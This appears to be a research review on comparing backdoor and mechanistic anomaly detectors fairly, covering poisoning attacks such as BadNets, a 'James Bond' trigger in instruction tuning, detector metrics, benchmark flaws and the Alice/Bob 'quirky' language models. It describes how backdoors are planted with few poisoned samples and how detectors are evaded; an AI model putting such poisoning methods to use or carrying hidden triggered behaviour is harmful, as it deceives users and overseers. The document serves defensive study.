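# Comparing anomaly and backdoor detectors fairly: shared tasks, models, metrics and baselines

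## What these detectors do and what a comparison of them consists of

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. Detectors are procedures that score how suspicious an input, a training example or a whole model is. Many now exist. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) analysed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. The results in such papers are hard to compare because "detector" covers several different tasks, and because a published result depends on the model, the data and the metric as well as on the method.

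### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, a much-cited example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto pictures of stop signs, labelled them as speed-limit signs and added them to an image classifier's training data. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean data, so a customer who tested it on ordinary signs would have noticed almost nothing. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

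In text, a name can serve the same purpose as the yellow square. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used "James Bond". They took negative sentences that mention the name, labelled them positive, and added them to the data used to train a language model to follow instructions. They then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen classification tasks that were not in the training data, and tested the model on them. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters classified nearly all of these texts as positive, while their accuracy on ordinary text did not change.

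Three numbers describe such an attack. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears (90.3% for the stop signs). Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The poisoning rate is M/N if the attacker altered M of the N training examples.

The definitions of all three vary. A sticker hides part of a sign, so it causes some errors even in an unpoisoned network. When Gu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a successful attack, accuracy on stickered signs was 82.0% for the unpoisoned network and 1.3% for the poisoned one. The definitions also differ for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Their "clean accuracy" is the share of untriggered outputs that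 stay in English, regardless of the quality of the text.

The poisoning rate for a given number of poisoned examples depends on the total they are divided by. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 250 altered images. That is 5% of the 5,000 images in one class and 0.5% of the 50,000 in the training set. In another of their experiments, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to the trigger, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training text and 0.00016% of the larger one's. If the count matters more than the share, enlarging the training set at a fixed poisoning rate makes the attack stronger.

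### Kinds of detection problem

Someone who holds the training data can search it for poisoned examples. The detector receives the whole training set, usually with a network trained on it, and returns one score per example. Tran and colleagues take all the examples with a given label and record the network's internal representation of each, meaning its activations at a late layer. They subtract the average representation and find the direction along which the representations vary most. An example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. Poisoned examples form a small group with a different average from the rest, so they get high scores if the gap is wide enough. The user removes the highest-scoring examples and trains the network again. On CIFAR-10, this often removed every poisoned image.

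A company that runs a model trained elsewhere has no training set to search, but it can check each input as it arrives. A run-time detector takes the model and one input, often with a small set of clean inputs for reference, and returns a score for that input. STRIP is a well-known example. As the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains, it mixes the incoming image with various perturbations and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning how widely they scatter. Low entropy suggests a trigger, because the perturbations change the predicted label of a normal image but a triggered image keeps getting the attacker's label.

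The hardest version of the task is to judge a whole model before it has received any triggered input. The detector gets either the weights or only query access, and returns one score for the whole model. For image classifiers, the same survey describes a search for the smallest change to an input that makes the network predict a given label. If one label needs an abnormally small change, that change is probably a trigger. Language models have no short list of labels to search in this way. *ToxScreen* (2026) sorts the methods for language models by what the defender can access. Some audit the model through its outputs, some extract memorised poisoned text from the weights, and comparatively few use internal representations without the training data.

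All of these are usually grouped under "backdoor defence" with methods that repair the model without detecting anything, as in *TED++* (2025) and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026). A good score on one detection problem is no evidence of performance on another, because the detectors rank different things: examples in one dataset, inputs to one model, or models in a collection. For example, the procedure of Tran and colleagues removes the highest-scoring examples under every label, whether or not any of them are poisoned. Even if it ranked poisoned examples perfectly, it could still fail to show whether a given dataset, or the model trained on it, contains a backdoor.

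The problems probably also differ in difficulty. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued that recognising a triggered input should be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", because the attacker's input is available to inspect. He expected this difference but had not measured it.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

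Christiano's essay was mainly about mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs on which a model reaches its output for internal reasons that are unusual compared with a trusted reference set. Spotting triggered inputs is a special case. For example, a model might predict what cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. Usually it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

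Christiano considers a function f, a set D of inputs on which f behaves normally, and a new input x*. The task is to determine how much of the gap between f(x*) and the average of f is explained by the normal reasons, meaning those that explain how f varies on D. This differs from ordinary outlier detection because the model may process an odd-looking input normally and an innocuous-looking one abnormally.

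Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in a post on empirical work in this area, turned the idea into a recipe for a task. It has these parts:

- a function f, in practice a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the behaviour of f is normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous;
- no labels during training to tell which untrusted inputs are anomalous.

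With such labels, the problem would be ordinary supervised classification. Only the evaluator uses them, to score the detector afterwards. In a backdoor task, f is the poisoned network, the trusted inputs are clean images or prompts, and the untrusted inputs are a mixture of clean and triggered ones.

The word "reason" is the weak spot because, as Jenner and his co-authors concede, it has no generally accepted definition. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the second mechanism themselves, so that they know which inputs trigger it. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that they test on backdoors because nobody can readily obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) note in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that the two tasks still differ,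 because backdoor detectors typically assume a rare codeword or pattern in the input, while anomaly detectors are supposed to work without any assumption about the cue.

Johnston and colleagues also separate two settings that change what a detector can achieve. In the online setting, the detector learns from trusted data alone and then evaluates each new input, which corresponds to catching a failure the first time it happens. In the offline setting, it also receives the unlabelled batch it has to evaluate and can use patterns across that batch. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses the terms in this sense, but security researchers use them differently. Abad and colleagues call a defence online if it runs while the model is in use, and offline if it runs separately, without time pressure. A detector fitted only to trusted data and run overnight on the previous day's inputs is therefore online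 in the first sense and offline in the second.

### A worked example

One simple online detector needs only a mean and a covariance. Run the model on the trusted inputs, record the activations at some layer, and compute their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds how much each activation varies and how strongly they vary together. The score of a new activation vector x is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

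d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the mean of the trusted data, scaling each direction by the data's spread in that direction. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) justifies this measure on the grounds that, under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution fitted to the trusted data, the inputs at the greatest Mahalanobis distance are the least likely.

Take a layer with two units and four trusted inputs, whose activations are (2, 2), (8, 8), (4, 6) and (6, 4). The mean is (5, 5). Each unit has a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4, because they tend to rise and fall together. For an input that lies u above the mean on the first unit and v above it on the second, the formula becomes

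d² = (5u² − 8uv + 5v²) / 9

A new input at (9, 9) is 5.66 from the mean in a straight line, and one at (7, 3) is only 2.83 away. But the trusted points are spread out along the diagonal, where the two units have equal values, and (9, 9) lies on that diagonal, so its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.89. The input (7, 3) has one unit high and the other low, which is rare in the trusted data. Its Mahalanobis distance is still 2.83, which makes it more suspicious than (9, 9) even though it is closer to the mean.

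The table adds five more test inputs. Three of the seven are truly anomalous, which the evaluator knows and the detector does not.

| Test input | Activations | Truth | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Distance across the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4) | normal | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| 2 | (6, 5) | normal | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 3 | (5, 7) | anomalous | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.41 |
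| 4 | (9, 9) | normal | 5.66 | 1.89 | 0.00 |
| 5 | (6, 3) | normal | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.12 |
| 6 | (7, 3) | anomalous | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 7 | (3, 8) | anomalous | 3.61 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| AUROC | | | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Suppose the user flags every input with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This catches inputs 6 and 7 but misses input 3, so the true-positive rate, the share of anomalies flagged, is 2/3. It also flags input 5, one of the four normal inputs, so the false-positive rate is 1/4. Lowering the threshold to 1 catches all three anomalies but raises the false-positive rate to 1/2.

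AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a detector without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, with ties counting half. Three anomalies and four normal inputs make twelve pairs. The anomaly has the higher Mahalanobis distance in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Chance performance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can be high even for a detector that does badly where false alarms must be rare.

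Straight-line distance gets only eight pairs right. The last column shows what an offline detector might do with all seven test inputs at once, without labels. Together, the inputs vary less than the trusted data along the diagonal but have about four times its variance across the diagonal. Whatever is new in the batch therefore probably lies across the diagonal, and measuring only in that direction gets eleven pairs right. One of the offline scores that Johnston and colleagues tried works this way, and their offline detectors did modestly better on average than their online ones.

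### The choices behind a published score

Any such number depends on six choices: the task, the model, the metric, the baselines (the simple or established methods that a new detector has to beat), the tuning, and the information given to the detector. A comparison is fair when these are the same for every detector, or when it reports the differences so that readers can allow for them.

Small changes to the comparison can alter the ranking in the table. Without input 4 in the test data, all three detectors score 8/9, or 0.89, so that single normal input produced the entire difference between them. If the input stays but the metric becomes the number of anomalies caught without a false alarm, Mahalanobis distance ties with the offline score at two out of three, and straight-line distance catches none. The choice of baseline also matters, because the offline score's result of 0.92 looks impressive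 beside 0.67 but much less so beside 0.83. A different network would have turned the same seven inputs into different activations, and Johnston and colleagues found that their detectors' performance varied significantly between two language models.

Tuning is harder to see from outside. Even the name "Mahalanobis distance" covers more than one detector. Johnston and colleagues computed the distance from a model's activations at each layer; *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) computed it from the outputs of probes, small classifiers attached to the layers. When there are fewer trusted inputs than dimensions, as is common for large models, Σ has no inverse, and someone has to decide which directions to drop. Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer at which their method had removed the most poisoned images on average. They found that many of the later layers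 worked, so the choice may have made little difference, but a defender who does not know which images are poisoned could not choose a layer this way.

Detectors differ just as much in what they receive. The procedure of Tran and colleagues needs the full training set and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. STRIP can work from a model's predictions alone. The method of Keenan and colleagues needs the weights and a small set of trusted inputs. It samples many slightly altered copies of the weights and checks whether the model's loss on a new input rises and falls with its loss on the trusted ones. If a table compares detectors like these without stating what each had access to, readers can't tell how much of a gap between two scores comes from the method and how much from the access.

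## What goes wrong when each paper uses its own setup

Researchers who propose a detector usually choose their own tasks, models, metrics and baselines, and often test on networks they have trained and poisoned themselves. Problems with this practice appeared early. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) built nine backdoored networks with a variety of triggers and found that none of five published defences worked on all of them.

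STRIP, the run-time check that perturbs each incoming image, did fairly well on a face-recognition network whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses. When set to reject 3% of clean images, it missed 10% of the triggered ones. At the same setting, it missed every triggered image when the trigger was a Post-it note on a traffic sign. It also missed 99% of triggered images when the backdoor moved each handwritten digit to the next class up, so it lacked the single target label that STRIP needs.

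Garg had co-written the paper on Fine-Pruning, another of the five. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses different neurons from the rest of the network. The evidence for this theory came from networks trained with a single group of settings. When Veldanda and Garg retrained the sunglasses network with other settings, such as a different learning rate, clean images activated the backdoor's neurons too. After pruning, the attack still worked on 96% of triggered images.

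### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues surveyed how researchers test backdoor defences in 181 papers from nine leading security and AI conferences. They also included STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which appeared elsewhere but are among the three most popular baselines. A typical paper uses three datasets, one to three types of network and up to five attacks, and compares its defence with five or six others.

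| Feature of the evaluation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
| Tests on ImageNet-1K | about 20% |
| Public source code | about 80% |
| Considers an adaptive attacker | about 58% |
| Reports attack success rate | about 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Reports clean accuracy | about 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Reports run time | about 5% |
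| Reports how stealthy the attack is | 9 of 183 |

MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, and CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes. ImageNet-1K has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper that reports the 73% figure describes it in two ways. Its introduction says these defences were evaluated "on" MNIST or CIFAR-10, while its conclusions say "only on". The weaker wording is probably right, because the paper also reports that most papers use three datasets, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 are only two.

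Papers are as uniform in their choice of attacks as in their choice of datasets. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, as do the five most common rival defences. Papers that use both CIFAR-10 and BadNets still differ in the network, the poisoning rate, the metric and the training settings, so they don't share a full benchmark and their scores remain hard to compare.

A defence that badly damages a network usually disables its backdoor too, so a paper that reports attack success rate without clean accuracy would make that defence look successful. Most papers also omit what the defence does to a network that has no backdoor, although that is presumably the usual case in practice.

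An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack to evade it. About 67% of the papers at security conferences consider such an attacker, compared with 55% at AI conferences. The scores in the remaining papers only show how well the detector works against attackers who don't know about it.

### The same defences under one setup

Abad and colleagues then ran a selection of published defences themselves. They give the number as 16 in the abstract and 15 in most of the text, probably because their list puts I-BAU and BAN on one line. They used three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K) and four network architectures (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16). The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. They used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and included unpoisoned networks for comparison. They ran each defence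 with the default settings from its official code. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

Many of these methods remove backdoors without detecting anything, so the main outcomes are the attack success rate and clean accuracy after the defence has run. The results are therefore evidence about how well any published score holds in other setups, and only indirect evidence about which detector is best. They also cover only images.

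Good results on MNIST rarely carried over to ImageNet-1K. In PDB, the defender plants a harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's. PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10% on MNIST, but did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K. NAD, which retrains a poisoned network to erase the backdoor, was among the best methods on both MNIST and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, it left networks with a clean accuracy of 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

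The attack success rates for such ruined networks are almost meaningless. A method called Reback also reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to 0.1%, and its attack success rate averaged 62.5% on networks that nobody had poisoned. A ruined network probably gives every image the same label, so its attack success rate is 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. Reback's averages of 62.5% and 57.1% match five runs in eight, and four in seven, scoring 100% while the rest score 0%.

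Only Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, worked well on ImageNet-1K, keeping clean accuracy at about 71% and attack success at or below 1.4%. On CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset, it left clean accuracy between 9% and 13%, and attack success reached 68% at the highest poisoning rate. A method that copes with a hard dataset or attack can therefore fail on an easier one. On CIFAR-100, incompatibility clustering, which filters the training data, left an attack success rate of 93.8% against BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the five attacks.

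Some of the attacks failed even when no defence was used. AdvDoor succeeded on 96% to nearly 100% of triggered images on CIFAR-100, but on less than 6% on MNIST and less than 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. Narcissus succeeded on less than 2% on each of those last two datasets. Any defence would look perfect against an attack that does not work, so Abad and colleagues left such cases out of their comparisons. They also found that many papers omit the attack success rate without a defence, so readers of those papers cannot tell how much the defence reduced it.

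### A ranking that depends on the poisoning rate

The CIFAR-100 results show how easily a ranking of methods can reverse. The table gives averages across attacks and architectures for four of the methods. I-BAU repairs a trained network by making it unlearn the backdoor, and AIBD does the same with techniques from research on adversarial examples.

| Method | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 20% poisoned |
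|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.0 | 23.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Metasift | 8.3 | 68.3 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| I-BAU | 24.6 | 26.2 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| PDB | 34.3 | 20.7 | 71.6 | 64.6 | 60.5 |

Suppose one paper compares the attack success rates of I-BAU and PDB at 0.5% poisoning, and another compares them at 20%. I-BAU wins by 9.7 points in the first paper, and PDB wins by 5.5 points in the second. Among the four methods, PDB moves from last place at 0.5% to first at 20%. Both papers would be accurate, and both poisoning rates are within the range that researchers use.

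PDB's clean accuracy is more than 20 points higher than I-BAU's at both poisoning rates. Without any attack or defence, the four architectures average about 80% on CIFAR-100, so I-BAU halves the accuracy of an unpoisoned network. At 0.5% poisoning, AIBD has a perfect score on attack success rate and would be the best method in the table by that metric alone, but it leaves the network hardly usable.

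The reversal may be partly due to a change in the mix of attacks, as well as to the poisoning rate. Narcissus leaves the labels of its poisoned images unchanged, so it can only alter images that already belong to the target class, and each class makes up 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set. The averages can therefore include Narcissus at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, but not at 5% and 20%. The attack success rate against PDB was 34.3% and 36.7% at the two lower rates and 22.0% and 20.7% at the two higher ones, so it dropped between 1% and 5%, when Narcissus could no longer be included. Abad and colleagues also found that Narcissus was much harder to stop on CIFAR-100 than simple triggers were. Part of PDB's apparent improvement under heavier poisoning may therefore come from an easier mix of attacks.

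Tuning could also change these numbers. The survey kept every default setting, describing this as the only fair and realistic option, but it concedes that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. The rule favours methods with good defaults over those that need adjusting for each dataset. I-BAU, for example, might keep more accuracy on CIFAR-100 if it were tuned.

### Variation between runs and between datasets

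Scores can vary between runs even when the setup is identical. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half.

Suppose that a defence's attack success rate has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. If two such defences are each run once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14 points, so a 10-point lead is weak evidence that one defence is better. With ten runs each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 4.5 points, and the same lead becomes fairly good evidence. The averages in the CIFAR-100 table pool many settings, which should cancel some of this noise, but a paper that reports one run on one dataset and one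 network has no averaging to reduce it.

To measure how well a defence carries over between datasets, the survey's authors introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score, or MADS. Take a defence d and an experiment e, meaning one combination of the other settings. Let ASR(d, e, i) be the attack success rate on dataset i, and μ(d, e) its mean over all n datasets. With E experiments,

MADS(d) = (1 / (E·n)) Σₑ Σᵢ |ASR(d, e, i) − μ(d, e)|

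For example, a defence might leave attack success rates of 5% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 40%, and the three rates differ from it by 35, 15 and 50 points. The score is the average of these differences, 33.3 points. A lower score means more consistent results.

A defence can score consistently on MADS and still work badly. Without any defence, BadNets on ResNet-18 succeeded on average 99.9%, 97.4% and 79.7% of the time on the three datasets. Putting these averages into the formula gives 8.4, which is fairly consistent even though nothing was done to stop the attack. The three methods with scores near zero were I-BAU, PDB and Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. On ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy was only 1% to 2% with I-BAU and 12% to 15% with Trap and Replace, and PDB failed altogether. A high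 MADS is a useful warning, but a low one needs to be read alongside the attack success rate and clean accuracy.

### The case study of model-level detectors

Three of the methods check whole models. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that an abnormally small change to the input can produce. Unicorn also tries to reconstruct the trigger, but allows for more kinds of trigger. BAN adds noise to a network's neurons to expose a backdoor. Some of the researchers who wrote the survey had also developed BAN.

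Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and counted how many each detector identified. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors across different architectures but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. Unicorn has no results on MNIST because it could not process greyscale images without modification.

This is weak evidence for ranking the three. With only ten models, each one changes the result by 10 percentage points. The count also covers only poisoned models, so a detector that flagged every model would score ten out of ten. The case study does support the narrower point that a detector that works well on BadNets and ResNet may miss an attack that keeps the correct labels.

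To address these failures, the survey concludes by recommending that evaluations include different kinds of dataset, network and attack, since adding more of the same kind provides little new information. It also recommends repeated runs with a measure of spread, run times, results on unpoisoned networks, and equal tuning effort for every method. Finally, it proposes a public list of baseline results that every paper would report. Such a list would help because few researchers with one new method could repeat the survey's experiments, which, including preparation and failed runs, used up a full year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

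### Detector papers in 2026

Papers from 2026 still mostly use their own models and data, though some of the collections are now very large. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained 5,124 backdoored and 382 clean image classifiers to test DFBScanner, which looks for unusual weights in a network's final layer. Although the models were their own, they made them mainly with the default settings of BackdoorBench, a shared code framework. They also reported false alarms on clean models and a run time of about a millisecond per model.

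In one paper's comparison, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of backdoored models with a false-positive rate of 0.95%. BARBIE, a detector published in 2025, came closest with 87.85%, but it also flagged 59.05% of the clean models. The paper suggests that its clean models, which were trained from scratch with different random seeds, were too varied for BARBIE's decision boundary. It had already re-optimised the fixed thresholds of three older detectors to be fair, because those thresholds stopped being optimal when the network or dataset changed.

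DFBScanner's own headline score also depends on the collection of models. It comes from a subset with 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, where the false-positive rate was 0.95%, or two false alarms. On a larger set with all 382 clean models, the true-positive rate was almost the same, at 97.22%, but the false-positive rate was more than four times as high, at 4.19%, or 16 false alarms.

In the same month, a team with the same lead author published a second detector, HTell, in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026). HTell feeds random noise into a network's last layers and looks for a label that comes up too often. The team tested it on a different collection, with more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, where it had a true-positive rate of 99.03% and a false-positive rate of 2.11%. These scores don't show which of the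 two detectors is better, because DFBScanner's collection has 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger, while HTell's has 14 architectures and 21 types of attack.

Both detectors are "data-free", meaning that they need no images from the defender. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tests earlier data-free methods on more than 30,000 models. The methods had strong published scores, but researchers had rarely tried them on pre-trained models, and they failed on most of these. The paper also introduces a new detector and reports that it beats the existing ones, so this collection of models also comes from people with a method to promote.

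Work on language models follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models with three kinds of backdoor: a simple trigger, one that depends on context, and one designed to evade detectors that inspect activations. They computed AUROC only on inputs for which the model behaved as intended, so they excluded triggered prompts that failed to set off the backdoor. Once a model had learned the simple trigger well, their method and the activation-based ones all scored above 0.94. Testing only this backdoor would have shown little difference between the methods.

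A new type of model may have no established baselines. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in masked words. It found no existing backdoor defences for them, so it adapted seven baselines from other kinds of model, including STRIP, and compared them on 40 backdoored models. If one of these baselines scores poorly, the cause could be the original method or the adaptation.

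Some papers even use a new unit of measurement. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a detector that repeatedly feeds a language model's output back to it as the next input and checks whether the backdoor appears. Across six backdoored models, this method found 23 triggers in 1,067 iterations, compared with 10 in 1,200 when the researchers repeated the same prompt. These counts allow a clear comparison of the two procedures, but triggers per iteration cannot be converted into an AUROC or compared with one.

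## What makes a detection task a fair test

Running every detector on the same task makes their scores comparable, but the comparison means little if the task is faulty. A valid task meets three conditions. First, the anomaly exists in the model, meaning the model processes the inputs labelled anomalous differently from the rest. Second, the evaluator's labels are correct. Third, there is no shortcut, which is a feature that separates normal from anomalous test cases but is unrelated to the anomaly of interest.

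An absent anomaly and a wrong label both pull scores towards chance. Suppose that a detector's true AUROC is A, that a share c of the inputs labelled anomalous are really normal, and that a share d of those labelled normal are really anomalous. If the mislabelled inputs are otherwise typical of their real class, the measured AUROC is

½ + (1 − c − d)(A − ½)

When c is 0.5 and d is 0, a perfect detector scores 0.75. Two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85 score 0.725 and 0.675, so the gap between them halves. A backdoor that works on only half of the triggered inputs has the same effect if the model behaves normally on the other half.

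Shortcuts can inflate detection scores. If every anomalous test image carried a watermark and no normal one did, a watermark detector would have an AUROC of 1 without using any information about the model.

### The quirky language models

One suite of tasks shows all three faults, and its developers published results before and after they tried to repair it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues introduced it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They took twelve sets of two-answer questions and labelled each question with both the correct answer and the answer from a faulty rule. They then fine-tuned eight base language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow the faulty rule when it contained Bob.

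The faulty rules imitate plausible mistakes. In the Hemisphere set, the question is whether a city lies in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob's answer depends on whether its longitude is greater than zero. In a set on natural language inference (NLI), the model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends on whether the second sentence has a negation word such as "not". In the Addition set, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Bob still gets some answers right, such as for Berlin, which is both north of the equator and east of Greenwich. The anomaly is therefore his use of the faulty rule, whether or not the answer is wrong. This fits the definition of mechanistic anomaly detection well.

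Mallen and colleagues mainly aimed to recover correct answers from the models' activations, but they also tested an anomaly detector. They scored each question for difficulty and used the easiest quarter, with Alice's name, as trusted data. The detector then had to tell Bob's prompts from Alice's on the hardest quarter. It used the Mahalanobis distance, computed on probe outputs from all layers. Its average AUROC across eleven of the twelve sets was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The remaining set, Population, was unusable because every question in its easy quarter had the answer "true".

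### Removing the name as a shortcut

In this test, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous prompt contained "Bob". A program that only checked for the word "Alice" would have scored 1. The detector used activations rather than text, but activations carry information about the words in a prompt, so it could have succeeded in the same way.

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that Mallen and one of his co-authors belonged to, tried to fix this in a later research update. The team drew up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data used 4 of the Alice-like names, and the test data used the other 12 and 12 Bob-like names. A detector that only checks whether a name is familiar gives every test input the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

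The best online detector in the update, which computed the Mahalanobis distance of the activations at each layer and combined the layers' scores, averaged 0.87. The best offline detector averaged 0.94. It used the quantum entropy score, which combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the test batch varies most, relative to the trusted data.

The fall from 0.95 to 0.87 is a poor measure of the new names' effect because the update also used raw activations instead of probe outputs, one base model (Mistral 7B) instead of eight, different prompt templates, and nine question sets instead of eleven. On the eight sets in both averages, the drop is larger, from 0.98 for one of the best probe types to 0.85. Johnston and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the names and keeping Mistral, the activations and the Mahalanobis score fixed. Detection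 became much harder on many sets and easier only on modular addition, so the old names had probably helped the original detector a good deal.

The table compares AUROCs for the nine sets. The last column comes from a later experiment with another base model, Llama 3.1 8B. All columns except the offline one use Mahalanobis distance.

| Question set | Original names, probe outputs | New names, Mistral, online | New names, Mistral, offline | New names, Llama, online |
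|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hemisphere | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Population | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| NLI | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
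| Published average | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Most of the offline detector's advantage comes from Sentiment and NLI. EleutherAI suggested that the offline problem may be easier here because Bob has a single unusual strategy, so the batch contains many examples of the same anomaly. If every anomaly were of a new type, the batch would help less. The gap between 0.87 and 0.94 may therefore be due as much to this suite as to offline detection in general.

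The new names may also have left a subtler shortcut. The models saw all 32 names during fine-tuning and had to learn which group each belonged to, so their activations may encode the group as well as the choice of rule. In the update, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.866 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree and 0.856 where they differ. A detector of either unusual reasoning or name groups should work in both cases, so these scores don't show which one it detects. The result on modular addition is more suspicious, because the update's Mahalanobis detector scored 1.00 even though Johnston and colleagues list it among the sets on which Mistral failed to learn the quirk.

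EleutherAI found some evidence of a real internal switch. The team replaced activations from an Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt and estimated which connections changed the answer. One connection between the last two layers had a large effect on several sets. This supports the first condition for a valid task, but it doesn't show that the detectors respond to that switch. A useful control would be a model that has learned to distinguish the two groups of names but answers correctly for both.

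### Two averages for the same detector

Johnston and colleagues (2025) report a score of 0.816 for the detector that scored 0.871 in the update, with the same model and type of activations. They do not explain the difference, but the other detectors' results give some clues.

| Detector on Mistral | First update | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.871 | 0.816 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.846 |
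| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.805 | 0.827 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.853 | 0.852 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.936 |

Local outlier factor measures how isolated an input is compared with its nearest trusted neighbours. Attribution methods replace activations with estimates of how much the model's answer would change if part of the network were altered. Probe shift is a variant that estimates the effect on a probe's accuracy.

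Two of the averages are identical to three decimal places, and two more are within 0.001. A harder version of the task would probably have changed them too, so the task is unlikely to be the cause.

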